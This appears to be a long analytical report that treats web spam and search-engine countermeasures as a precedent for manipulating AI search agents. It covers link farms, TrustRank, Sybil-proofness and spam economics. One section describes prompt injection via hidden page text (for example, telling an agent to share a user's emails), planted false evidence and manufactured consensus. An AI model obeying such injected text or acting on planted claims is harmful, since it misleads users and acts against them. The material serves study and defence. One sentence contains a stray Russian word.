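# Web spam and search-engine countermeasures as a precedent for manipulating AI agents

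## What web spam is and how AI agents came to face it

Web spam is web content, or links between web pages, that people make mainly to deceive a ranking system rather than to serve readers. It is nearly as old as web search. By May 1996 the *Boston Herald* was using the word "spamdexing" for the practice of loading pages with hundreds of stray terms so that search engines would list them. For the next quarter of a century, spammers targeted search engines and, through them, the people who clicked on the results. Large language models (programs that learn to write from vast amounts of text) now also search the web, read what they find, recommend products and sometimes act for users. People who want to influence those recommendations have started writing web content for the models.

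### How search engines rank pages, and why rank is worth money

A search engine works in three stages, which Google calls crawling, indexing and serving. Programs called crawlers download pages and follow their links to discover more. The engine then analyses each page, groups near-duplicates and stores the results in an index, a very large database. When someone types a query, the engine looks up matching pages and ranks them. Google sells advertisements but doesn't accept payment for a higher rank, so anyone who wants a page to rank higher has to change something the engine measures.

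*Web Spam Taxonomy* (Gyöngyi and Garcia-Molina, 2005), an early and detailed account, divides these measurements into relevance and importance. Relevance is how well a page's text matches the query. Importance is how popular the page is regardless of the query, which engines infer largely from the links that point to it. The classic relevance score multiplies two numbers for each word in the query: the word's share of the page and its rarity across the collection. In the paper's example, "apple" makes up 6 of a page's 30 words (0.2) and occurs in 4 of 40 documents (so its rarity is 40/4, or 10), for a score of 2. The page's owner has little control over the word's rarity, but can type "apple" ten more times, which raises its share to 16 words in 40 and doubles the score to 4 without helping any reader. Google now uses hundreds of factors, and many still have this weakness because they stand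 in for quality and people outside the company can change them.

Pages that rank high in search results get far more clicks. The European Commission's *Antitrust* (2017), a press release on a €2.42 billion fine against Google, reports that the first page gets about 95 percent of all clicks on unpaid results, even on desktop computers. The top result got about 35 percent, and the first result on page two got about 1 percent. Moving the top result to third place cut its clicks by about half, which suggests that position itself matters, though part of the gap could exist because better pages rank higher. *Beyond Rankings* (Fubel, Groll and colleagues, 2023) examined more than 6 million clicks from Google to 43 online shops and found that position was the strongest predictor of clicks.

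As an invented example, suppose searches for antivirus software produce 10,000 clicks a month on unpaid results, one visitor in a hundred buys, and the vendor pays the referring site $40 per sale. At the Commission's click rates, the top site would earn $1,400 a month and the first site on page two would earn $40.

A high rank draws attention to a result but doesn't necessarily lead to a sale. *The Power of Rankings* draws on a field experiment in which the travel site Expedia varied the order of its results. Position affected which offers people looked at, but not what they bought once they had looked. Similarly, a person who lands on a bad antivirus page can still decide to leave. A user who relies on an AI agent hands over some of that decision as well.

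### The main kinds of web spam

Keyword stuffing means filling a page with the words that people search for. One example in Google's current spam rules is a block of text listing every city that the page's owner wants it to rank for.

Cloaking means showing the crawler one page and the visitor another. For instance, the crawler might see a page about travel destinations while the visitor sees one about discount drugs. Cloaking doesn't raise a page's score by itself. Gyöngyi and Garcia-Molina class it as a hiding technique because it keeps people from seeing the stuffed version of the page.

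A link farm is a set of pages built to link to a target page and raise its importance score. For example, someone might register two hundred cheap domains, put a few paragraphs on each and link them all to one antivirus shop to make it look popular. Link farms were once prohibitively expensive, but by 2005 the falling price of domains and hosting had made them common.

A content farm mass-produces cheap articles to match popular searches and earns money from the advertising around them. Such a site might have forty thousand articles like "how to speed up a slow laptop", each written in twenty minutes. Google's rules now classify much of this as "scaled content abuse", whether people or programs do the writing.

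Spammers who abuse a trusted host exploit a reputation that someone else earned. For example, a medical site carries a third party's page about the "best casinos", and the page ranks well because of the medical site's reputation. Buying an expired domain has a similar effect (Google's example is casino content on the site of a former elementary school). The cheapest method is to post a link in a blog comment or forum thread, which requires no deal with the site's owner and often escapes their notice. Text that ordinary account holders can post in this way is called user-generated content.

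Fake reviews work in online marketplaces much as link farms do in web search. A seller pays fifty people, or opens fifty accounts, to give a product five stars, and the product moves up the rankings. Security researchers call accounts, sites or reviewers "Sybils" when one party controls them and presents them as independent. The sites in a link farm are also Sybils.

### From stuffed pages to AI answers

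Spammers adopted these tricks roughly in the order that ranking systems made them profitable. In the mid-1990s, search engines mostly matched words, so spammers stuffed pages with keywords and hidden text. In 1998, Google's founders and two colleagues described PageRank, which scores pages by their incoming links, and links became worth faking and then worth selling. By 2005, researchers had a workshop on web spam, and comment spam on blogs was growing. Content farms flourished until Google targeted them with its Panda update in 2011, and its Penguin update targeted link schemes in 2012. Over the same period, fake reviews spread on shopping and travel sites. In March 2024, Google added more rules, including one against buying expired domains to exploit their existing reputation (Google, 2024).

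An AI search engine retrieves web pages and has a language model write one answer from them. *Unveiling the Resilience of LLM-Enhanced Search Engines against Black-Hat SEO Manipulation* (Chen, Hong and colleagues, 2026) dates Perplexity to December 2022, Google's AI Overviews to May 2024 and ChatGPT's search function to October 2024. A year later, OpenAI released Atlas, a browser with an "agent mode".

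Google changed its definition of spam in response. In March 2025 the definition covered content designed to deceive users or manipulate Google's systems "in order to rank highly". It now also covers attempts "to manipulate generative AI responses", a clarification that Google's *Latest documentation updates* dates to May 15, 2026. The same page has later entries for a guideline on fake and undisclosed incentivized reviews, in July, and a change to how Google enforces its trusted-host policy in the European Economic Area, in August.

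### What an AI agent does with one question

An AI agent is a language model that searches, reads and uses tools over several steps to complete a user's task. If a user asks, "Which antivirus should I install?", the agent first interprets the query, retrieves pages and summarizes them, the same steps that Chen and colleagues found in ten AI search engines. The agent can then also act on the answer. An outside author, such as a dishonest vendor, can write on their own pages or on pages that other people maintain but that allow strangers to post.

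The model first decides whether to search, then usually rewrites the user's question. The question might become "best antivirus Windows 11 2026", "antivirus independent lab test results" and "is built-in antivirus good enough". Google calls a batch of related queries like this "query fan-out" in its guide for site owners. The vendor cannot edit these queries but can guess them and publish a page to match each guess.

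The system then sends the queries to a search engine or its own index, collects candidate pages and often reranks them. At this stage the vendor can try every existing web spam technique, since a page that manipulates the underlying search engine's ranking may reach the model.

The agent then reads the search results. *How Much Can We Trust LLM Search Agents?* (2026) divides what the model sees into three parts: each result's address, title and snippet (the short extract under the title); the text of any page the agent opens; and the set of results taken together. Outside authors can shape all three. The snippet matters because an agent may choose which pages to open from titles and snippets alone. An honest page can also contain text by other people. For example, a computer magazine's careful antivirus comparison may have forty reader comments underneath, six of them from an antivirus vendor.

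When the agent writes its answer, it has to weigh sources against each other, and agreement among them is an obvious cue. So the vendor publishes the same claim on what look like a testing institute, a news site and a forum. This is manufactured consensus, in which one party produces several sources that appear independent and support the same claim. The vendor wants endorsement, meaning that the agent itself recommends the product. Being retrieved or cited helps the vendor less, since an answer might cite its page only to warn against it.

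Finally, the agent may act by downloading the installer or paying for a subscription. Browser agents can work from a screenshot of a page, its underlying code, or its accessibility tree (a structured description that screen readers also use). Whoever wrote the page therefore supplies the price, the button and the download link as well as the argument. If the agent installs the program without asking, the user has no chance to read and question the recommendation.

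### False evidence and injected commands

A web page can mislead this agent by giving it an order, which is called prompt injection. OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) defines it as instructions that someone places in outside content to make the model do something the user did not request. *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* (2026) traces the weakness to application developers putting their own instructions and other people's text into a single stretch of natural language, with no reliable boundary between the two. Fortune (2025) gives the example of text that is invisible to a human visitor and tells the agent to share the user's emails.

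A page can also give the agent false evidence. "Product X came first in the 2026 laboratory tests" is a lie if no such tests took place, but it contains no order, and it would mislead a human shopper in the same way. The journalist Thomas Germain needed only a false blog post to get chatbots to report his supremacy among hot-dog-eating technology reporters, as Germain, in *I hacked ChatGPT and Google's AI*, recounts. The evidence need not even be false. *Lazy Grounding* (2026) describes an attack that uses correct facts about a nearby question, which an agent then carries over to the question it was supposed to answer. (Last year's test results for this year's product would be a case.)

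Either kind of attack can use hidden text. *How Much Can We Trust LLM Search Agents?* compares commands and third-person claims in the same hidden part of a page. A better rough test is whether the words would influence a human reader. The test has borderline cases, and OpenAI reports that the most effective real attacks increasingly resemble social engineering, the kind of persuasion con artists use. For example, a page stating that the user's IT department has already approved an installer is both making a false claim and pushing for action.

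The distinction still matters for defence, because a developer can reasonably aim for an agent that never obeys outside text, but an agent that never believed it would have no reason to search. This report focuses on false evidence from here on. *Is Deep Research Reliable?* (2026) also leaves instruction-level attacks out of its threat model.

### Where honest optimization ends

Search engine optimization (SEO) means changing a site so that it ranks higher in search. Much of it is harmless or useful, such as writing clear titles, making pages load quickly, and using the same words customers use. "Black-hat" SEO breaks the search engine's rules. Generative engine optimization (GEO) is the newer practice of writing and placing content so that AI-generated answers use, cite or recommend it. It too can be honest or deceptive.

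People have never agreed on what counts as web spam. Gyöngyi and Garcia-Molina define it as any action intended to boost a page's ranking without improving its true value. They mention stricter writers, who считают any change made to a page solely because search engines exist to be spam, and SEO firms, which used the term only for ranking on topics unrelated to the page. If a vendor types "antivirus" six more times on a page that really is about antivirus software, that is spam under the first two definitions but legitimate under the third.

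Under Google's rules, whether a link or page is spam depends largely on its purpose. A site may sell links as advertising if it marks them as sponsored in the page's code, but selling them to pass on ranking credit is spam. Google would probably allow a coupon section that a newspaper runs openly with a partner. Outside the European Economic Area, it would probably act against an anonymous page of links to CBD oils that was copied from a marketplace onto a business publication's site. Google's human reviewers look at authorship, design and duplication, and treat no single factor as decisive, so even a person with time to investigate has to infer the purpose.

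GEO has the same difficulty. Google advises site owners to offer a distinct point of view, such as a first-hand review, because its AI systems look at a variety of sources. But a review from a customer invented by a dishonest vendor may look identical to one that an honest vendor asked a real customer to write. Google adds that seeking inauthentic "mentions" across the web "isn't as helpful as it might seem". That may be right, but Google also has good reason to discourage the practice.

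### What a precedent can show

Thirty years of web spam can show how people behave when a program's output is worth money and anyone can write part of its input, including who enters the business, what they spend, and which defences made a trick unprofitable and for how long. It cannot show how often a fake review will mislead a language model. A search engine ranks pages using measurements, while an agent also reads sentences and draws a conclusion, so a trick that stopped working on search engines might work on agents, or the reverse. The record is also biased because researchers can only count the spam that somebody caught. Lessons from search are therefore hypotheses about agents, and they need to be checked against evidence from AI systems.

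Three questions let us compare the older evidence on web spam with the newer evidence on AI agents. The first is who profits, and at what cost. In the invented antivirus market, a spammer who earns $1,400 a month from the top place will spend $500 a month to keep it. A defence that raises that cost to $2,000 a month can succeed without catching anyone, because the spammer would lose money by continuing.

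Each side also adapts. An attack success rate (the share of test cases in which the system endorses what the manipulator wanted) describes one set of pages against one version of a system, and both may have changed a month later.

Links, star ratings and agreement among sources suggest that other people vouch for something, but they lose their value when one party can produce them in bulk. Computing Reviews' *Adversarial Information Retrieval*, an essay on search spam, points out that new web content costs almost nothing to produce and that the web has no central authority to anchor trust. Some defences rely on scarcer things, such as domain registrations and internet addresses, but these help only partly. An agent comparing antivirus reviews needs a similarly scarce signal, and it isn't obvious what that would be.

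## What theory says about rankings that authors try to manipulate

In the late 1990s, links seemed to give web search a signal that page owners couldn't produce at will. The owner of a page could repeat the word "antivirus" as often as they liked, but a link from someone else's page required that person's consent. Google's founders developed PageRank, which used links to calculate a score for each page. Computer scientists and economists have since worked out how far a spammer can inflate such a score, and how much preventing this harms honest people.

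### PageRank and the hope that it would resist manipulation

PageRank treats a link as a vote and gives more weight to votes from pages that score highly. Brin and Page, in *The Anatomy of a Large-Scale Hypertextual Web Search Engine*, explain it with an imaginary "random surfer" who usually clicks a random link on the current page but sometimes gets bored and jumps to a random page anywhere on the web. A page's PageRank is the probability of finding the surfer there.

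Let c be the probability that the surfer clicks a link (the usual value is 0.85) and N the number of pages on the web. Then:

PageRank of A = (1 − c)/N + c × (the sum, over all pages that link to A, of each page's PageRank divided by its number of outgoing links)

The first term comes from the random jump and is the same for every page, while the second comes from links. Suppose a computer magazine's page has 60 times the average PageRank and links to 20 pages, including an antivirus shop. Each link carries 3 times the average, so the shop gains 0.85 × 3, or 2.55 times the average. Because every score depends on other scores, the search engine starts with equal scores and reapplies the formula until they settle. For 26 million pages, this took a few hours in 1998.

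Brin and Page knew that companies were already manipulating search engines for profit. They were most confident about a variant of PageRank in which the bored surfer always jumps to one chosen page or group of pages, writing that this "can make it nearly impossible to deliberately mislead the system". In *The PageRank Citation Ranking* (1998), Page, Brin and colleagues were similarly confident about personalized versions. They conceded that someone could buy links on important sites, but thought the expense would keep this under control.

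Gyöngyi, Garcia-Molina and Pedersen (2004) recall in *Combating Web Spam with TrustRank* that people also originally considered the plain version of PageRank, in which the surfer can jump to any page, highly resilient to spam. They thought so because changing the links in a small part of the web has little effect on a score that depends on the whole web.

### The arithmetic of a link farm

The plain version is vulnerable because the first term of its formula gives every page (1 − c)/N, or 15 percent of an average score, just for existing. That amount is tiny, but a spammer can collect it a thousand times by creating a thousand pages.

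Gyöngyi and Garcia-Molina (2005), in *Link Spam Alliances*, worked out the best way to do this. Suppose the dishonest antivirus vendor owns a target page and k farm pages. The farm pages link only to the target, and the target links back to all of them. Some outside pages also link to the target, perhaps because the vendor has posted in forums, and those links carry a total score of λ. Write p for the target's PageRank. Each farm page receives its allotment plus an equal share of what the target passes back:

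farm page = (1 − c)/N + cp/k

The target receives its own allotment, the score from outside links, and the score from k farm pages:

p = (1 − c)/N + cλ + ck × (farm page)

Substituting the first equation into the second gives p = (1 − c)(ck + 1)/N + cλ + c²p. Solving for p gives:

p = cλ/(1 − c²) + (ck + 1)/((1 + c)N)

If every page on the web has at least one outgoing link, the average score is 1/N. With c = 0.85, no outside links and 1,000 farm pages, the target therefore scores 460 times the average (851/1.85). N cancels out, so the farm's advantage over an average page does not shrink as the web grows.

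| Arrangement, with no outside links | Target's score (average page = 1) |
|---|---|
| No farm | 0.15 |
| 1,000 farm pages, target doesn't link back | 128 |
| 1,000 farm pages, target links back | 460 |
| Two 1,000-page farms, each target linking only to the other | 851 |
| 10,000 farm pages, target links back | 4,595 |

The links back matter because they send score around a loop. A share of c², or 72 percent, of the score that leaves the target returns after two clicks and then goes around again. These repeated returns multiply the target's score by 1/(1 − c²), or about 3.6. Gyöngyi and Garcia-Molina prove that no other arrangement of the same pages gives a single target a higher score. To reach this maximum, the farm pages must link only to the target, the target must link only to farm pages, and every outside link must point at the target.

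Two spammers can do better by cooperating. If each target page links to the other spammer's target instead of to its own farm pages, score moves from the farm pages to the targets, while the total across both farms stays the same. In larger groups, the gains depend on who links to whom. Gyöngyi and Garcia-Molina calculated scores for ten farms with between 1,000 and 10,000 pages each. When every target linked to every other, all ten gained, and the smallest gained most. When the targets linked in a ring, the largest farm scored lower than it would have alone, so its owner might want payment for staying.

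A small farm that raises a site's PageRank to 460 times the average couldn't overtake the most famous sites, but it might easily overtake other antivirus shops. In a 2003 crawl of 31 million sites that Gyöngyi, Garcia-Molina and Pedersen used, the 86 highest-scoring sites had 5 percent of all PageRank, or about 18,000 times the average each. The next 665 sites had another 5 percent, or about 2,300 times the average each. By the formula, a farm of about 5,000 sites would reach that second group.

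The model assumes that the search engine indexes every farm page and counts it like any other. In practice, large farms are often machine-made, and their regularity makes them easier to detect. One early detection method looked for improbably many pages with exactly the same number of links, and most of the pages it found were spam. Spammers can make their farms less regular, but this lowers the score somewhat. PageRank is only one part of a search engine's ranking, so multiplying it by 460 doesn't guarantee a place on the first page of results.

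### Restarting from pages that people have checked

A search engine can stop giving pages credit merely for existing. In TrustRank, which Gyöngyi and colleagues proposed, a human expert checks a small set of "seed" pages, and the bored surfer jumps only to the ones that pass. Each page then divides its trust among the pages it links to, with 15 percent lost at each step. The method relies on what the paper calls "approximate isolation", the observation that good pages seldom link to bad ones because their authors have little reason to.

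For the link farm, the change removes (1 − c)/N from both equations, and the solution becomes:

p = cλ/(1 − c²)

Here λ includes only trust from outside the farm. The formula no longer depends on the number of farm pages, so a vendor with a million pages and no links from trusted parts of the web scores zero.

Gyöngyi and Garcia-Molina describe a spam detector that uses the same idea. It calculates each site's score twice, once with the ordinary random jump and once with jumps only to known good pages, and looks for sites whose score is much lower the second time. On a full index from AltaVista, then a major search engine, the method flagged 25,000 sites, about 95 percent of which were targets of very large link farms.

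TrustRank also changes what the vendor should buy. Linking back still multiplies any incoming trust by 3.6, but one farm page now does this as well as a thousand, so the vendor should spend the rest of the budget on raising λ. Even under plain PageRank, a good link can replace many farm pages. A page with 3,000 times the average score and 20 outgoing links passes 150 times the average along each one. According to the formula, one such link raises the target's score as much as 1,000 farm pages do. If farm pages cost 50 cents a month each, the vendor should be willing to pay up to $500 a month for the link. Under TrustRank, no number of farm pages can replace the link, so the vendor should be willing to pay up to the value of the extra sales. PageRank's inventors expected cost to deter people from buying good links, but under TrustRank those links become the main way to manipulate rankings,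 which helps explain the trade in bought and stolen links.

Gyöngyi and colleagues tested TrustRank on AltaVista's August 2003 crawl, with several billion pages grouped into 31 million sites. To choose seeds, they first looked for sites from which a surfer could reach many others. Spam sites were overrepresented among these because some spammers had copied the entire Open Directory, a large volunteer-maintained list of websites, onto their own sites. The researchers therefore removed sites that no major web directory listed, examined the top 1,250 of the rest, and accepted 178. An identifiable institution, such as a university, company or government body, controlled each seed.

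The researchers then drew a separate sample of 1,000 sites, weighted towards those with high PageRank, and could classify 748 of them: 613 as good and 135 as spam. They sorted sites by PageRank into 20 groups, each with 5 percent of the total score. Almost 20 percent of the classified sites in the second group, which a farm of about 5,000 sites could reach, were spam. In the ninth and tenth groups, half were spam. After the researchers re-sorted the sites by TrustRank, the top five groups contained virtually no spam, and spam sites from the second PageRank group had fallen by seven groups on average.

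TrustRank did less well as a filter for the whole web. Keeping only the top ten groups would have raised the share of good sites in the sample from 82 to 86 percent, but the search engine would have lost 45 percent of the good sites. More than a third of the 31 million sites had no incoming links, and TrustRank gives such sites a score of zero whether they are honest or fraudulent.

There are two reasons to discount the result. One of the researchers classified all the sites himself, though only after watching search-company experts at work. More importantly, the crawl predates the method's publication, so spammers had no reason yet to adapt to it. TrustRank could detect the spam of 2003, which spammers had built to fool other rankings, but the test doesn't show how the method would have performed a year after a search engine adopted it.

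An adapting spammer would attack approximate isolation, the assumption that good pages seldom link to bad ones. Gyöngyi and colleagues mention that spammers post links on unmoderated message boards and publish "honey pots", useful resources that attract honest links and pass score to hidden spam. In their seven-page example, a good page mistakenly links to a bad one, and the bad page scores 0.13, higher than the 0.12 of one of the good pages.

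A short list of seeds also helps honest sites near a seed and hurts those far away. *Graph Ranking and the Cost of Sybil Defense* (Farach-Colton, Farach-Colton and colleagues, 2018) analyzes this as a game between rankers and spammers. It compares ranking methods by spam resistance (roughly, how hard it is to gain rank by adding pages and links) and distortion (how much the defence changes the ranking of honest pages). The well-studied methods, including the original PageRank, do badly on at least one of the two. A variant that does well on both calculates a separate score from each of several trusted starting points and keeps the lowest. A spammer who gets an excellent link near one starting point gains little, because the score from some other starting point will still be low.

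### False identities and the limits of equal treatment

TrustRank gives some pages a privilege that others lack. Cheng and Friedman (2005), in *Sybilproof Reputation Mechanisms*, proved that a ranking needs some such privilege to resist false identities, or Sybils. They studied rules that score every participant using a network of links or ratings. Such a rule is symmetric if, like PageRank, it uses only the shape of the network and ignores who the participants are. Apart from trivial rules that score everyone equally, no symmetric rule can stop participants from improving their rank with Sybils.

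To prove this, suppose an honest testing laboratory outranks the dishonest vendor. The vendor copies the entire network, creating a fake counterpart for every participant and every link. The network now has two identical halves, and nothing in its structure shows which one is real. A symmetric rule must therefore give the fake laboratory the same score as the real one, so the vendor now controls an identity that ties with the laboratory. This argument applies to any symmetric rule, however it calculates scores.

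The theorem assumes that identities and links are free and that the ranking rule uses no other information. Neither assumption fully holds, because domains cost money and a search engine can consider a site's age or its owner's other sites. But these limits offer less protection than they seem to, because a spammer can manipulate PageRank with a crude link farm and doesn't need to copy the whole web, which nobody is going to do.

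Measuring trust from a fixed, trusted source does help. Cheng and Friedman also showed that certain asymmetric rules are Sybil-proof. One kind treats each link as a pipe with limited capacity and measures how much trust can flow from a chosen source to each participant. Trust can reach a cluster of fake identities only through links from honest participants. Creating more fakes adds no capacity to those links, so no fake can receive more trust than the spammer could have received under a single name. TrustRank falls slightly short of this standard, because a spammer with one extra page can still multiply incoming trust by 3.6.

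Results like these depend on their definitions. In 2011, Seuken and Parkes showed that reputation systems with three properties can't prevent strongly beneficial Sybil attacks. *Achieving Sybil-Proofness in Distributed Work Systems* proves that this impossibility doesn't hold under a more rigorous definition of benefit. In *Provably manipulation-resistant reputation systems*, Christiano (2016) argues that the field resembles cryptography before it had formal foundations. Many systems rely on keeping their algorithms secret, staying out of high-stakes uses, or having side information about who is malicious. He proposes a system with a provable guarantee under very pessimistic assumptions, so the impossibility theorems don't rule out strong defences in general.

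The copying argument also applies to AI agents. An agent that accepts whatever claim appears on most of the sites it retrieves is following a symmetric rule, and a vendor could defeat it by publishing more sites than everyone else. An agent that gives extra weight to publishers it recognizes works more like TrustRank, except that the publishers serving as its seeds may not have been checked by anyone.

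### Cheap names and distrust of newcomers

People can also use a new identity to escape a bad reputation. Friedman and Resnick (2001), in *The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms*, describe a woman who invented an eating disorder and an abusive boyfriend to win sympathy in an online support group. When the members found her out, she moved to another group, and later to a third. After a similar deception in a group for parents of premature babies, the members had a coordinator verify that people really were such parents, and the suspicious atmosphere discouraged some newcomers.

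Friedman and Resnick model this as a game in which many players meet in random pairs each round. If both cooperate, each gets 1 point. If only one cheats, the cheat gets 2 and the victim loses 1. If both cheat, neither gets anything. Some players leave after each round and new ones replace them. Everyone can see the record attached to each name.

If names are permanent, a mild punishment is enough to sustain full cooperation. Players cheat anyone who broke the rules in the previous round and cooperate with everyone else. A player who breaks this rule by cheating gains 1 point immediately but loses 2 points in the next round if they are still playing. Cheating therefore brings no net gain on average as long as no more than half the players leave each round.

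If players can change names freely, a cheat can come back as a newcomer, and the next partner will cooperate. In theory, the players could deter cheating by threatening to stop cooperating altogether after a single offence by anyone, but one malicious player or one mistaken keystroke would then end cooperation for everyone. Friedman and Resnick therefore assume a small rate of malice or error. They prove that no equilibrium (a set of strategies from which nobody gains by deviating alone) can then produce substantially more cooperation than one in which newcomers "pay their dues" by accepting bad treatment from established players.

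Nobody can tell an honest newcomer from a cheat with a new name, so both must receive the same treatment. That treatment deters cheating only if anyone who starts again loses at least as much as cheating gains, and honest newcomers lose the same amount. When an established player cheats a cooperating newcomer, the two together earn 1 point instead of the 2 they would have earned by cooperating. The missing point is the "social cost" in the paper's title.

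Later work supports the general pattern. *The evolution of cooperation under cheap pseudonyms* studies populations in which successful strategies spread, and finds that players who judge others by reputation must rarely cooperate with strangers if they are to defeat players who keep changing names. Kamei, an economist at Durham University, ran a laboratory experiment in which people could hide their identities. When hiding was free, enough people hid to make cooperation fail. When hiding cost something, almost everyone showed their identity and cooperated. The experiment used a simple game between people who could see each other's records, so it supports the mechanism but doesn't show how large the effect would be on the web.

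Friedman and Resnick consider two ways to reduce the burden on newcomers. An entry fee lets people trust newcomers immediately, but keeps out anyone for whom joining is worth less than the fee. A better remedy, where it's feasible, is a certificate that gives each person exactly one pseudonym for a given community without revealing who they are. But an authority has to check that each person gets only one, and the web has no such authority for its sites.

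The model also assumes that the public record shows every offence. On the web, a search engine or a reader has to notice the deception first, so a spammer may keep a good reputation for years. Distrust of new names also makes old ones more valuable, and a spammer can avoid that distrust by buying an expired domain. An AI agent that discounts unfamiliar testing laboratories would protect its user from one that the antivirus vendor had just invented, but it would also put honest new laboratories at a disadvantage.

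### Ranking as a contest between authors

Authors respond to the ranking and to each other, including honest authors who would never build a link farm. The link-farm model leaves out these responses because it assumes that one spammer acts while the rest of the web stays the same. A second body of theory therefore treats ranking as a game in which the search engine announces a rule, authors choose what to write, and readers get the resulting pages.

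*A Game Theoretic Analysis of the Adversarial Retrieval Setting* (Ben Basat, Tennenholtz and Kurland, 2017) uses game theory to examine the probability ranking principle, the basis of most search methods, which is to list pages in order of how likely they are to be relevant. The paper proves that this principle, though sensible for a fixed collection of pages, can be suboptimal once authors rewrite their pages in response to the ranking, and that adding some randomness can sometimes serve readers better.

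Suppose, for example, that of every 100 people who search for "antivirus", 60 want a program for a computer and 40 want one for a phone. Three equally skilled authors each write one page and care only about ranking first. The probability ranking principle always places a page about computers above a page about phones, because the computer page is relevant to more searchers. All three authors therefore write about computers, each ranks first a third of the time, and the 40 people who want a phone program find nothing useful.

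Now suppose that whenever both kinds of page exist, the engine puts a phone page first 40 percent of the time. An author who switches to phones comes first 40 percent of the time, up from a third. The other two each come first 30 percent of the time. Neither gains by following, because two phone pages would share the 40 percent and get 20 each. All 100 searchers can now find a useful page among the three results, although on average 48 of them have to look past the first. The randomness reduces the number of people the first result suits from 60 to an average of 52, but it gives an author a reason to write the missing page.

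These games usually assume that the search engine can judge relevance correctly and that authors differ only in topic or skill. Spammers deliberately violate the first assumption. Random variation in the ranking may even help them, because it sometimes puts a page first that would never have got there on merit. The models also treat relevance as separate from truth, so an invented laboratory test of phone antivirus programs could be highly relevant to someone searching for such tests.

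In *Information Retrieval Meets Game Theory* (2017), Raifer, Raiber and colleagues studied how authors behave in practice by running repeated ranking competitions. Students edited documents to rank higher for given queries, saw the resulting ranking, and edited again. Their main strategy was to gradually make their documents more similar to those that had ranked first in earlier rounds. The researchers could use a few measures of how the documents had changed to predict with high accuracy which ones would rise to first place, without knowing the ranking formula.

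The theoretical analysis supports imitation as a strategy for authors who don't know the ranking formula. It uses regret, the difference between what an author got and what the best choice in hindsight would have given them. A cautious author picks the option with the smallest worst-case regret. An original page might do very well or very badly under an unknown formula, but last round's winner is known to do well under it, so staying close to that page limits the author's possible regret.

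This suggests that a spammer may only need to see which pages rank highest, without inside knowledge of a search engine or of the language model in an AI agent. However, the students competed over text alone, on a small set of queries and with frequent feedback. An antivirus vendor may have to wait weeks for a search engine to respond to a change, and can't easily tell whether the text, the links or a competitor's mistake affected its ranking.

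Language models have made it much less work to write documents that compete for rank. Bardas, Mordo and colleagues (2025), in *Prompt-Based Document Modifications In Ranking Competitions*, had language models rewrite documents for higher rank and entered them as competitors. The rewritten documents rose in the rankings while staying largely faithful to the originals, so this was closer to honest optimization than to spam. But a dishonest author can use the same procedure without keeping the document faithful to the original.

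Imitation also makes copied claims look like independent evidence, a problem that none of these models was designed to measure. If ten honest antivirus reviewers all copy the structure and claims of last month's top page, their pages will agree even though no single party controls them. An agent that counts them as ten independent opinions will overestimate the evidence, and if a vendor gets one false claim into the top page, other people may repeat it for free.

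## Field measurements of the search-spam business

The theory of link farms and cheap names assumes that someone will find it profitable to build the farm. From about 2010, several groups of computer scientists bought links, placed orders at counterfeit shops and infiltrated a network of hacked sites to find out how much spammers earned.

### The profit condition

The profit from a spam site is:

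profit = (daily earnings × days before removal) − set-up cost

In a hypothetical case, a spam site costs $200 to set up and earns $15 a day, so it breaks even after about 13 days. If the search engine takes 60 days to remove it, the spammer makes a $700 profit. If removal takes 20 days, the profit is only $100, so cutting the site's life by two-thirds cuts the profit by six-sevenths. If removal takes less than 13 days, the spammer loses money on every site and has no reason to build another.

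A defender can therefore shorten the site's life, raise its set-up cost or reduce its daily earnings. Spammers adjust the same numbers in their own favour. For example, a spammer who can reuse a removed site's text and links may need only a $10 domain to replace it, which the new site earns back in less than a day, so the removal costs the spammer only the part of the investment that can't be reused.

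### How much spam searchers meet

*Detecting Spam Web Pages through Content Analysis* (Ntoulas, Najork and colleagues, 2006), an early attempt to count spam, used 17,168 hand-judged pages, of which 2,364 (13.8 percent) were spam. The researchers' detection program caught 2,037 of the spam pages and missed 327. It made 526 errors in total, so the other 199 must have been good pages wrongly flagged as spam. The study could count only spam that a judge recognized, and a count of pages can't show how often spam reached searchers or whether it made money.

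Later researchers counted search results instead, and their findings varied widely with the searches they chose. Wadleigh, Drew and Moore ran 225 searches for 25 brands between January and August 2014 for *The E-Commerce Market for "Lemons"*, and 32 percent of the results led to sites selling counterfeits. John, Yu and colleagues, who built a detector called deSEO in 2011, found at least one malicious link among the top results in 36 percent of the Google and Bing searches they sampled. That figure is much less alarming than it sounds, because a search counted even if only one link in ten was malicious.

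John and colleagues also analyzed a single attack that used more than 5,000 hacked domains and drew more than 81,000 visits, or about 16 per domain. With so few visits, an attacker who paid $200 to set up each site could not expect to recover the money.

### What a trending search was worth

When news breaks, people suddenly search for words that few pages contain, so spammers face little competition for a few hours. In *Fashion Crimes*, Moore, Leontiadis and Christin (2011) tracked how spammers exploited this from July 2010 to April 2011. They collected Google's list of fast-rising searches every hour and ran each search on Google and Yahoo every four hours until three days after it left the list.

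The researchers used Google's blacklist to identify sites that spread malicious software. They also looked for ad-filled sites, which surrounded scraps of copied news with advertising. One ad-filled site appeared in the results for 549 trending searches, and a screenshot of it shows eight words of the actual article. Ad-filled sites appeared for 77 percent of the trending searches but made up only 3 percent of the results. The researchers traced these sites to 629 domains. Nearly a third of the domains belonged to one tightly linked cluster, which suggests that a single operator or a group of partners was running a link farm.

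To estimate visits, Moore and colleagues multiplied the popularity of each search by the share of people who click at the site's position. This gave 4.3 million visits a month to ad-filled sites. They then estimated what an average visit earned:

- Advertisements that pay per click brought in 1.8 cents. (About 94 percent of visits went to sites that carried them, an assumed 2 percent of visitors clicked, and a click paid 97 cents.)
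- Banners brought in 0.3 cents.
- Commissions on sales brought in 0.2 cents.

The total is about 2.3 cents a visit, or $98,000 a month for all the sites. This is an average over the nine months, including the weeks after Google's February 2011 quality update reduced their traffic. Google's usual 32 percent share of advertising revenue would come out of this total, and the servers for the largest cluster would have cost about $21,700 a month.

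Malicious sites had far fewer visitors: about 49,000 people a month reached one that Google's blacklist hadn't yet caught. Spammers who exploited trending searches mostly promoted fake antivirus software, which shows people a false warning and charges them to remove an infection they don't have. Other researchers had obtained the financial records of three such businesses and found that 2.16 percent of people who saw the warning paid, at an average of $58. At that rate, the malicious sites earned $1.25 a visit, 55 times as much as ad-filled pages, or about $61,000 a month. Moore and colleagues concluded that spammers could substitute one business for the other, so a crackdown on ad-filled pages might push some of them into fraud.

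These estimates are accurate only to within an order of magnitude. The 2 percent click rate, for example, is based on a remark by one Google employee, and the malware figure assumes that every malicious site sold fake antivirus programs.

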